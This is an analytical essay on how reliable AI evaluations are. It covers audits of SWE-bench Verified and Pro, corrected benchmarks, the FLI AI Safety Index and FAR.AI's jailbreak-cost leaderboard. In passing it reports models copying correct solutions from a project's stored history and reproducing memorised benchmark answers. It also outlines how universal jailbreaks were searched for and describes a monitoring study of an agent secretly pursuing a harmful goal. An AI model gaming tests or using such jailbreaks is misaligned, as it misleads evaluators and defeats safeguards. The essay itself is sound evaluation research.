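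SWE-bench Verified was a standard part of model announcements for about 18 months. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped using it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any faults they found.

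Of those 138 problems, 82 (59.4%) had serious faults. That rate applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 are about 16% of the full benchmark, but the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems, some of which may also be faulty.

In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In 26 others, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. For example, one problem from the mathematics package SymPy described a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

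The audit also found signs that models had seen the answers in training. To test for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these required an option called edit_only, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the approximate version of Django that had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, several times the gap between the leading models.

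OpenAI advised other developers to report SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It had checked Pro for the same signs of memorised answers and found fewer and milder cases. But it audited the quality of Pro's tests only after recommending it, so developers who followed the advice had good evidence about memorisation but very little about whether the tests were fair.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reported the results of that later audit. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8, 2026, less than five months after the original advice. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

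An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed every suspicious task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

The engineers were told to judge each task from its description, tests and reference solution before looking at the automatic analysis, which was a sensible protection against deference. But they knew the filter had flagged every task they reviewed, which may have made them more inclined to find fault. The filter could also have missed broken tasks among the 445 it passed, which would make the 30% figure too low.

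The top score of 80.3% is higher than it should be if 30% of the tasks are broken. It corresponds to about 587 passes, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete work, but that was the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. The other broken tasks it passed must have had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. A model could pass some of those by guessing well, or by finding the answer somewhere it shouldn't have.

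### Who adopted SWE-bench Pro, and when

Most of the rival companies that use Pro started before OpenAI recommended it, so they were not deferring to that recommendation. Anthropic gave a Pro score for Claude Opus 4.5 in the system card, a technical report published with the model in November 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) used Pro on December 11, and OpenAI used it again a week later to promote its new coding model, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025). Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19, 2026, four days before OpenAI's recommendation. *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a review by the software vendor Verdent, cites Google's model card and gives the model a Pro score of 54.2%.

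These companies couldn't have been deferring to OpenAI's advice, because OpenAI hadn't yet given it. The dates don't rule out that they copied one another, but they also shared a good reason to use Pro, since the best models were bunched near 80% on Verified and had much more room to improve on Pro. When evaluators respond to the same evidence in the same way, their agreement is shared judgement. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have felt bound to keep using Pro. A later Anthropic system card, probably the one for Claude Opus 4.6, has a section on SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version but none on Pro.

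The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, is a better candidate for deference because it used SWE-Bench Pro after the advice. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS fixed several problems in the testing software, then checked its set-up by reproducing the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This check could confirm that CAIS ran the test as OpenAI did, but not that the test was sound, because a faulty test will reject the same correct answers whoever runs it. CAIS may also have had its own reasons for choosing Pro, so the timing is only weak evidence of deference.

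The evaluators that dropped Pro don't seem to have simply followed OpenAI either. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its coding index in mid-June, about three weeks before OpenAI withdrew its advice. Its reason was also different, since it had found that some models copied the correct solution from a project's stored history of changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the older benchmark "Flawed", drawing on the organisation's own review. Epoch AI still publishes scores with that warning, though OpenAI had urged developers to stop.

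The early trust in Verified may fit the theory better. In November 2025, Anthropic described the benchmark's problems as "verified by human engineers to be solvable", which was OpenAI's original claim. Three months later, OpenAI found that at least 82 of the 500 were extremely hard or impossible to solve fairly. Most companies probably relied on the original review instead of repeating it, partly because of the benchmark's name. But they may have kept using Verified for so long as much because comparable scores were convenient as because they believed the review was right.

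### Whether the order of models changed

The companies' own scores give different orders on the two benchmarks.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 50.8% |

GPT-5.1 is last on both, but the other three are in opposite orders. Three of the six pairs reverse, so Kendall's tau is 0.

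That number overstates the reversal. The top three scores on Verified are within 0.9 points of each other, or about five problems out of 500, which is a statistical tie. The gaps on Pro are wider, but each company tested its own models with its own software. Anthropic describes Pro as a set of 1,865 problems, while OpenAI reported results on the public part, so the two scores may not cover the same tasks. The table is good evidence that Verified could no longer separate these models, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that GPT-5.2 was the best of them at coding.

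OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since it stopped using a test on which Opus 4.5 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 and recommended Pro, on which GPT-5.2 was ahead. However, it had been reporting Pro scores since December, published examples of the first test's faults that anyone can check, and later withdrew its support for Pro as well. Self-interest may have influenced the timing of the switch, but it doesn't explain the first test's faults.

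Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve. This change allows a cleaner comparison because one organisation produced both sets of scores. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with the newer Fable 5 came first at 77.

Codex had scored 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. The numbers fit an index that weights three tests equally. If so, Codex would have scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on Pro, raising its average by 11 points. It isn't clear how much of this came from faulty tasks and how much from rivals copying solutions, but replacing Pro with DeepSWE moved Codex past a competitor even though Codex itself had not improved.

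### Repairing a test instead of dropping it

Epoch AI found faults affecting 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and published a corrected version in June 2026. That rate is higher than OpenAI's estimate for Pro, but FrontierMath stayed in use because Epoch AI could repair it. OpenAI didn't own Pro, so it could only advise people about it. OpenAI had made Verified and could have removed the 82 faulty problems, but the models would still have memorised the answers to the others.

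Correcting a benchmark's errors can change scores as much as switching to a new benchmark. OpenAI had reported 14.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on Tier 4, the hardest part of the original FrontierMath. On the corrected Tier 4, Epoch AI lists OpenAI's December 2025 model at 46%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's February 2026 model at 27% each. Some of OpenAI's rise may come from different settings or a different version of GPT-5.2. OpenAI's model leads Gemini by 19 points on the corrected version, but comparing the old 14.6% with Gemini's new 27% would suggest that Gemini was much better at these problems.

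Evaluators who aren't in charge of a test can sometimes repair it too. Anthropic did this with the airline section of τ²-bench, in which a model plays a customer service agent. The airline's rules forbid changes to basic economy bookings, and the scoring treated refusal as the correct response to any request for one. Claude Opus 4.5 found that it could upgrade the ticket to a class that allowed changes and then change the flight. This followed the letter of the rules, but the test counted it as a failure.

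Anthropic corrected several faults of this kind and sent the fixes to the benchmark's makers. With the corrections, Opus 4.5 rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 70% to 77.4%, and the older Claude Opus 4.1 from 63% to 77.9%. Opus 4.1 had trailed Sonnet 4.5 by 7 points and now led it by half a point. A company has an obvious conflict of interest when it corrects a test on which its own new model does badly, and Opus 4.5 gained the most here. Anthropic published both sets of scores, so readers can at least see what the correction changed.

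The next month, OpenAI left the airline section out of its GPT-5.2 results because of poor grading. OpenAI may have found the faults itself or relied on Anthropic's account. Either way, an outsider would see only that two companies rejected the same test within a few weeks.

### Researchers who distrust the rankings they use

Asking people why they chose a model or a test can reveal reasons that dates can't. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers (six graduate students and two postdocs) for 30 to 45 minutes each about how they choose AI models. The researchers generally distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide.

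An unreliable ranking can still be better than nothing, and someone who uses it to narrow a long list to five models before trying them is giving weak evidence roughly the weight it deserves. This isn't necessarily deference, or even much of a paradox. Leaderboards also had less influence on these researchers than the study's title suggests, since five of the eight knew little or nothing about them before the interviews.

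Deference to colleagues was clearer. Seven of the eight relied mainly on other people's recommendations, and one said these accounted for 90% of their usage. A researcher who worked on computer systems had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. Much like Cleo, the researcher could see which model colleagues had chosen but apparently had little evidence about which was best. Other recommendations probably came with reasons. A colleague who has used a model for months on similar work may know more about its usefulness than anyone could learn from a leaderboard.

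Sadeghi and colleagues also found that researchers in natural language processing felt they had to compare their work with the best published results, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. This is conformity without a cascade, because a researcher can respond to the pressure while being sure that the benchmark is poor. An audit may not end it, because people who already distrust a test learn little from hearing that it is flawed. They may need to know that everyone else is about to stop using it, which they could learn from a public announcement by a leading company.

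Eight interviews can't establish how common any of this is. The team recruited through one university and participants' contacts, and the interviewees use rankings but don't run them. The study shows that deference occurs among people who choose models, but it isn't evidence that organisations like Epoch AI or F5 Labs defer to one another.

### AI panels that argue until they agree

Researchers can study deference more directly in AI models, because they can record each model's answer before and after it sees the others'. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answer difficult multiple-choice questions with ten options each, on subjects from law to chemistry. The models gave a probability for each option in each of four rounds, and from the second round on, they also saw a summary of the others' reasoning and probabilities.

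When the models disagreed at the start, they ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer 23.9% of the time. This is close to the 25% in the cascade example only by coincidence, since the rate depends on how hard the questions are. Because the models had disagreed on these questions, many would have been answered wrong even without a debate. Overall, debate followed by a majority vote was more accurate than a vote without debate.

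Wang and colleagues attribute the false agreement to social reinforcement. That is possible, but their models could read one another's arguments, so bad arguments may have persuaded them instead. To show deference, the experiment would need a comparison group that saw the others' answers without the reasoning. It would also help to know how often models abandoned a correct initial answer.

The experiment does show how much information can be lost when models report only a verdict. Suppose three models all choose B, with average probabilities of 50% for B and 35% for C. Their vote is unanimous, although C is still a serious possibility. Wang and colleagues built a filter that averages the probabilities and keeps every option above a threshold, set so that it should keep the correct answer about 95% of the time. In 81.9% of the cases that ended in false agreement, the filter didn't settle on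 a single answer, so the system would have referred the question to a person. Simpler rules based on the same probabilities caught about as many of these cases. Human evaluators could get some of the same benefit by publishing how confident they are, which would give later evaluators more information than a yes or no.

### When models repeat the group's answer

In a safety task from *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google read records of an AI agent's work and rated how suspicious its behaviour was from 0 to 10. The agent was secretly pursuing a harmful goal in 25 of the 50 records. After rating a record separately, the models discussed it in a chat of up to ten rounds, with messages of about seven words, and tried to agree on a rating. Each model then gave a new rating in private.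 The instructions allowed it to keep its original rating, adopt the group's or choose another.

On the records with a hidden goal, 417 of the 447 later ratings (93%) repeated the group's number exactly. This looks like strong deference, but the groups' agreed numbers also had less error than the averages of their members' original ratings. This held for 19 of the 25 records when the groups were combined. The highest average rating for any harmless record barely changed, from 2.7 before discussion to 2.8 after it, so the models did not simply become more suspicious of everything.

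A model that replaces its rating with a better one may have learned something from the discussion, or it may have copied the group when the group happened to be right. The count of 417 doesn't separate these cases, because both produce the same final number.

A separate experiment by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues is more informative, though it wasn't about safety. Models estimated the number of discs in a jar, and in one version they could see each other's estimates but couldn't talk. They still became more accurate, which makes sense because another model's estimate is evidence even without an explanation. They improved more when they could talk, so the discussion must have added something beyond the numbers. This supports persuasion as part of the explanation, at least on this task.

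Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve through discussion. If discussion helped just by making a model think again, the copies should have improved too, so the gain in mixed groups apparently came from differences between the models. Mixed groups weren't always the best choice, though. Google's model alone beat them at counting discs and forecasting football results, and Anthropic's alone beat them at reviewing research papers, but nobody could have known beforehand which model would win at which task.

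None of these experiments put a model in Cleo's exact position, where it has good private evidence but sees a wrong public verdict given without reasons. An experimenter could test this by showing safety judges a false verdict, supposedly from an earlier judge, and counting how many correct ratings they abandon.

Discussion also reduces the number of separate opinions in a set of ratings, even when it makes each rating more accurate. Each record in the safety experiment received 18 later ratings from six groups of three. Members of a group nearly always gave the same number, so the 18 ratings amount to at most about six separate opinions.

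## The AI Safety Index over four editions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which experts grade companies instead of models. A company's grade depends on its policies, testing, record of harm and openness, as well as its models' benchmark results.

### How the panel grades a company

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, from summer 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, so the incidents later that summer did not affect the grades. They drew on company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey sent to the companies, and gave every reviewer the same file.

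The seven reviewers, who are academics and governance specialists, gave each company a letter grade in each domain, based on fixed standards rather than comparison with the other companies. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and not all of them graded every domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers (A is 4.0, C is 2.0, F is 0), averaged the grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. It published these averages and some of the reviewers' comments, but kept the individual grades confidential.

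All seven reviewers read the same file, so they could all make the same mistake if the staff missed an incident or a company exaggerated its testing. The institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

### Ranks and scores since 2024

The *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies. The institute added DeepSeek in the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), Alibaba Cloud in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and Mistral in 2026.

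| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (2.13) | 1st (2.64) | 1st (2.67) | 1st (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 3rd (1.32) | 2nd (2.10) | 2nd (2.31) | 2nd (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 2nd (1.55) | 3rd (1.76) | 3rd (2.08) | 3rd (2.01) |
| Meta | 6th (0.65) | 5th (1.06) | 6th (1.10) | 4th (1.32) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 4th (1.11) | 6th (0.62) | 5th (1.12) | 5th (0.88) |
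| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 8th (0.98) | 6th (0.87) |
| xAI | 5th (0.75) | 4th (1.23) | 4th (1.17) | 7th (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | 7th (0.37) | 7th (1.02) | 8th (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 9th (0.33) |

The Future of Life Institute hadn't published a Winter 2026 edition by early October, but the previous winter's edition came out in December, so the next one isn't late.

Seven companies appear in both the Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 editions. Meta and Z.ai both passed xAI between the two, but the other 19 of the 21 pairs of companies kept their order, so Kendall's tau is (19 − 2)/21, or 0.81. Between consecutive editions, tau was 0.60 from the first to the second (six companies), 0.90 from the second to the third (seven), and 0.64 from the third to the fourth (eight).

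The two summer rankings agree better than the two most recent ones, even though they are twice as far apart in time. For the same seven companies, tau between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 is 0.71. Z.ai moved ahead of Meta in Winter 2025 and fell behind again in the next edition. Its winter lead was 0.02 points, and the companies from fourth to eighth place were all within 0.19 points of each other. Much of the movement in the lower half could be closely matched companies changing places by chance.

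The top three are much better separated from the rest. Their order has been the same for three editions, and in Summer 2026 third-placed Google DeepMind was 0.69 points ahead of Meta. The only change among them came in Summer 2025, when OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. The institute's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), attributes this partly to OpenAI publishing its whistleblower policy and sharing information for the index. OpenAI may not have become any safer, since a company can rise by disclosing a policy it already has.

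Letter grades and ranks are poor guides to how much a company's score changed. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C between the last two editions because its score fell by 0.03 points and crossed a grade boundary. DeepSeek lost 0.55 points and fell one place, while xAI lost 0.52 points and fell three places.

### Why xAI fell and Meta rose

The domain grades show where the two companies gained and lost ground.

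| Domain | xAI, Winter 2025 | xAI, Summer 2026 | Meta, Winter 2025 | Meta, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- | D | D+ |
| Current harms | F | F | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | C | D | D- | D+ |

xAI's biggest losses were in governance and information sharing. Reviewers found no defined decision-maker in its safety framework and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. One saw "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, which had no data on whether its models could automate AI research. They also criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of children, but xAI already had an F for current harms.

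Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, run more internal and external tests, and extended its bug bounties to catastrophic risks. Reviewers also noticed that its attitude towards those risks changed after a leadership reshuffle. Its grade for current harms fell, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's company survey for Winter 2025 but not for Summer 2026, while Meta answered only the Summer 2026 survey. Replying is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, raising this one from F to A would add 0.4 points to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. xAI led Meta by 0.07 in Winter 2025, so its fourth place may have depended on answering the survey.

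An effect of 0.07 is far too small to explain xAI's loss of 0.52 points or Meta's gain of 0.22. A reply can also help indirectly by supplying evidence that companies rarely publish, for example on whistleblowing. But Z.ai replied both times and still lost 0.24 points, so a reply doesn't guarantee a better grade. DeepSeek replied neither time and lost slightly more than xAI.

The institute kept all 35 indicators from the Winter 2025 edition and added two to the current harms domain, one on how companies respond to safety incidents and one on military use. The new indicators can't have caused Meta's rise, because Meta's grade in that domain fell.

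The new indicators may have affected how far xAI dropped, though. A rough check is to average the five domains other than current harms, assuming that the institute rounds domain scores down to a letter as it does overall scores. In Winter 2025, xAI is clearly fourth on this average, at about 1.3 to 1.4. In Summer 2026, Meta has about 1.4 and xAI has between 0.64 and 0.78, too close to Z.ai and Alibaba (both around 0.7) to rank the three. Meta would therefore have overtaken xAI even without the new indicators, but xAI might have finished fifth or sixth instead of seventh.

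The panel also changed after Winter 2025, when Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left and Robert Trager joined. If the six reviewers who stayed gave a company a D both times, the two who left had given it a C, and the newcomer gave it an F, its average would fall from 1.25 to 0.86 without any reviewer changing their mind. Even if this happened in all six domains, the company's overall score would fall by 0.39 points, less than xAI's did. The effect could be larger if fewer people graded each domain, but to account for xAI's loss, the change of reviewers would still have to lower its score in nearly every domain.

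Stricter reviewers are a more plausible partial explanation. Compared with Winter 2025, six of the eight companies got lower grades for risk assessment, six for information sharing and five for governance. In governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F. DeepSeek and Z.ai had received Ds in the previous edition, so reviewers may have become less willing to give credit where evidence was missing. Stricter grading could account for some of xAI's decline, but Meta rose in all three domains while most other companies fell. Meta's rise is therefore better evidence than xAI's fall of a real change in the company, or at least in what it disclosed.

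### A steady order and weaker pledges

The top of the ranking hardly changed in Summer 2026, but reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI's updated framework also lets it adjust requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

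A ranking doesn't show a decline that every company shares. Scores based on fixed standards should show it better, but the average score of the four companies rose slightly, from 2.04 to 2.07. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks, the domain where its weaker pledge should have counted most, rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-.

The grade most likely rose because it covers a whole domain, including both gains and losses. Reviewers praised Anthropic's framework for its detailed definitions and threat models and its provisions for outside review. If most reviewers gave these improvements more weight than the weaker pledge, the grade would rise even though all of them disliked that pledge.

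Companies could defend the change by arguing that pausing alone would give the lead to a less careful rival, and that a conditional promise is better than an absolute one they would break. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if well-resourced competitors in several countries stop too, on terms everyone can verify. But the institute points out that these proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Reviewers also saw a danger in making each company's safeguards depend on its competitors', since a company that weakened its safeguards would give the others a reason to do the same.

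### What the confidential grades would show

Readers of the index can't tell whether an average of 2.0 means that six reviewers all gave a C or that three gave an A and three gave an F. In the second case, replacing one reviewer could move the average by more than half a point.

How much the reviewers disagree also determines which places in the ranking are secure. Suppose each reviewer's grade for a company typically differs from the panel's average by a full letter, after allowing for reviewers who are strict or lenient with everyone, and that these differences are unrelated across domains. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, the gap between two companies' overall scores would have a margin of error of about 0.43 points. Meta's lead of 0.67 over xAI would be safe, but Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek would be in a statistical tie, as would the five companies from fourth to eighth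 in Winter 2025. If reviewers typically differed by only half a letter, the margin would be about 0.21. Alibaba's lead over xAI would then be just large enough to count as real, but xAI's lead of 0.18 over DeepSeek could still be due to chance. The actual spread of grades would show which of these two assumptions is more accurate.

The institute keeps the grades confidential "to ensure candid assessment". The concern is reasonable because AI safety is a small field, and a professor who publicly fails a company may later need its funding or access to its models, or have students who want to work there. Companies could also lobby reviewers who gave them low grades.

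But the institute could show how much reviewers disagreed without naming them, by publishing the number of reviewers in each domain and the spread of their grades. It could also publish how much the average grade changed among reviewers who graded a company in both editions, which would largely settle how much the new panel affected the grades. With only a few reviewers per domain, someone might guess who gave an unusual grade, so a single measure of spread would be safer than a full list of grades.

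### Criticism of the index

Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that people can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey. The lack of a survey response explains some of the missing evidence, but it doesn't address whether the framework is fair to open models. One indicator asks whether companies stop users from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is very hard to do once people have their own copies. Most of the other indicators apply equally well to open models, and a company that releases them can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy.

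A similar objection applies to the grades of Chinese companies. Hardin acknowledges that the index rewards self-governance and public disclosure, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, while China relies more on binding regulation. For Winter 2025, the institute provided context on Chinese regulation and added two reviewers, one of them the Beijing-based researcher Yi Zeng. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and Z.ai's from 0.62 to 1.12. The institute kept both the regulatory context and Zeng for Summer 2026, when the scores fell again, so their addition can't fully explain the swings. Still, swings this large within half a year are hard to attribute to the companies alone.

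The institute also isn't neutral, since it campaigns for AI regulation. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which the institute counts among its own projects. Reviewer Sneha Revanur leads Encode, another group that campaigns for regulation. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and reviewers can give the statement no weight. With equal weighting, the statement would count for less than 2% of the overall score. Readers who disagree with the institute about regulation have more reason to discount the grades for information sharing, which also depend on a company's lobbying, than the grades for testing.

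Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out an apparent contradiction in Anthropic's first place. Reviewers criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used its system, and that such a use wouldn't have crossed the company's red lines because a person made the final decision. Anthropic's grade for current harms nevertheless rose from C+ to B- in the first edition to include military use. Since reviewers choose their own weights, readers can't tell how much the issue counted against the company, or whether its benchmark results outweighed it.

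Ranking first in the index also means less than being the "safest AI company", since even Anthropic earned only a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. A company could publish an excellent framework and then release a model that is easy to jailbreak, and months might pass before the next edition reflected it.

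## What a ranking can say when no failure has been found

It is hard to rank models by counting failures when some of them haven't failed. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran into this problem when it launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. The leaderboard compares how well the safeguards of leading models withstand jailbreaks, and two of the four models had no failures of the kind it counts.

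### The price of a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests of a given type. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and the team tried 1,500 combinations on every model. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and experts guided the choice of the other 500. The team first tested each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half moved on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half moved on to the full set of 72. This screening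 probably missed few effective jailbreaks, since one that works exactly 75% of the time would fail the first screen only about 3% of the time.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
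| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Judging by the figures, the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

Grok came out weaker than Gemini in both the random and the expert-guided search, and Timm and colleagues got the same order under every variation of the cost calculation they tried. In F5's August security index, Claude Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (*AI Insights August 2026*, 2026). The size of the gap between Grok and Gemini is less certain. The random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok as on Gemini, while the expert-guided search found 1.7 times as many.

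The dollar figures also depend on what counts as a separate jailbreak. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber, its weakest domain. Timm and colleagues also calculated a stricter cost, which counts near-duplicates as partly the same discovery and adds the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. On that measure, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The announcement also wrongly describes the $58 attack as working across every domain. That figure is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and none of Grok's worked in biology.

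### How much a clean record rules out

A test with no failures still puts a limit on how often a model fails. Suppose the model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

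p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on a model's failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. After 400 such trials, the number of text requests in HarmBench, the limit is 0.75%. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. But at 0.75%, a model that answers a million similar requests would give about 7,500 harmful responses. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

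A model that fails once in 200 requests has a 13% chance of passing all 400 trials and tying with one that fails once in 100,000. The rule also assumes that trials are independent. When failures share a cause, as some did in summer 2026, a record with no failures is weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests.

For FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations, the limit is 0.3%. If the program drew them evenly from the whole pool of 100 million, as many as 300,000 of the untested combinations could still work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

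### Where the $14,200 comes from

When a search found nothing, Timm and colleagues couldn't divide its cost by the number of discoveries, so they used the rule of three and divided by 3. The result, "more than $14,200", is a lower limit on the average cost per discovery. A lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, someone trying them at random would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100.

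FAR.AI's claim of a gap of more than a hundredfold depends heavily on the cost per combination used in the calculation. Working combinations made up 6.3% of the random sample for Grok and at most 0.3% for the two leaders, so they are at least 21 times rarer in the leaders. The published costs differ by a factor of 245. The remaining factor of almost 12 must come from a higher cost per combination.

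The $14,200 figure looks like a common ceiling, not a separate estimate for each model. It also appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, where random search found nothing on any of the four models. If Grok's search cost was spread evenly over the five domains, the rule of three would give a biology limit of about $240. The stricter cost measure raised Grok's cyber figure about ninefold, and a similar increase here would still put the limit far below $14,200. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may well be more expensive to test than Grok, but the factor of 21 is safer to rely on than the $14,200 figure.

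### A tie that one discovery would break

The two leaders share first place because the search found no difference between them, which doesn't show that they are equally secure. Suppose FAR.AI ran another 1,000 random combinations and one worked on Claude Fable 5 but none on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol would then rank first by number of jailbreaks found. But if the two models were equally secure, a single jailbreak would be just as likely to be found in either, so they would still be statistically tied.

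If a search of the same size and cost found one failure in Fable, the calculation would divide by 1 instead of 3, and Fable's entry would change from "more than $14,200" to about $42,600. A reader who compared that estimate with Sol's lower limit might conclude that Fable was more secure, even though it had just failed.

FAR.AI could learn more about the top two models from results below the 75% threshold. It claims in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), that they "did not fail once", but this is true only of universal jailbreaks. A combination that produced harmful help on half of the requests in a domain would not count as one. Timm and colleagues chart each model's average attack success rate, which could distinguish two models that both have a count of zero.

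A jailbreak from outside FAR.AI's pool would be harder to fit into the ranking. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, reports that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. That is strong protection, but it suggests both companies' models have weaknesses that a longer search would find.

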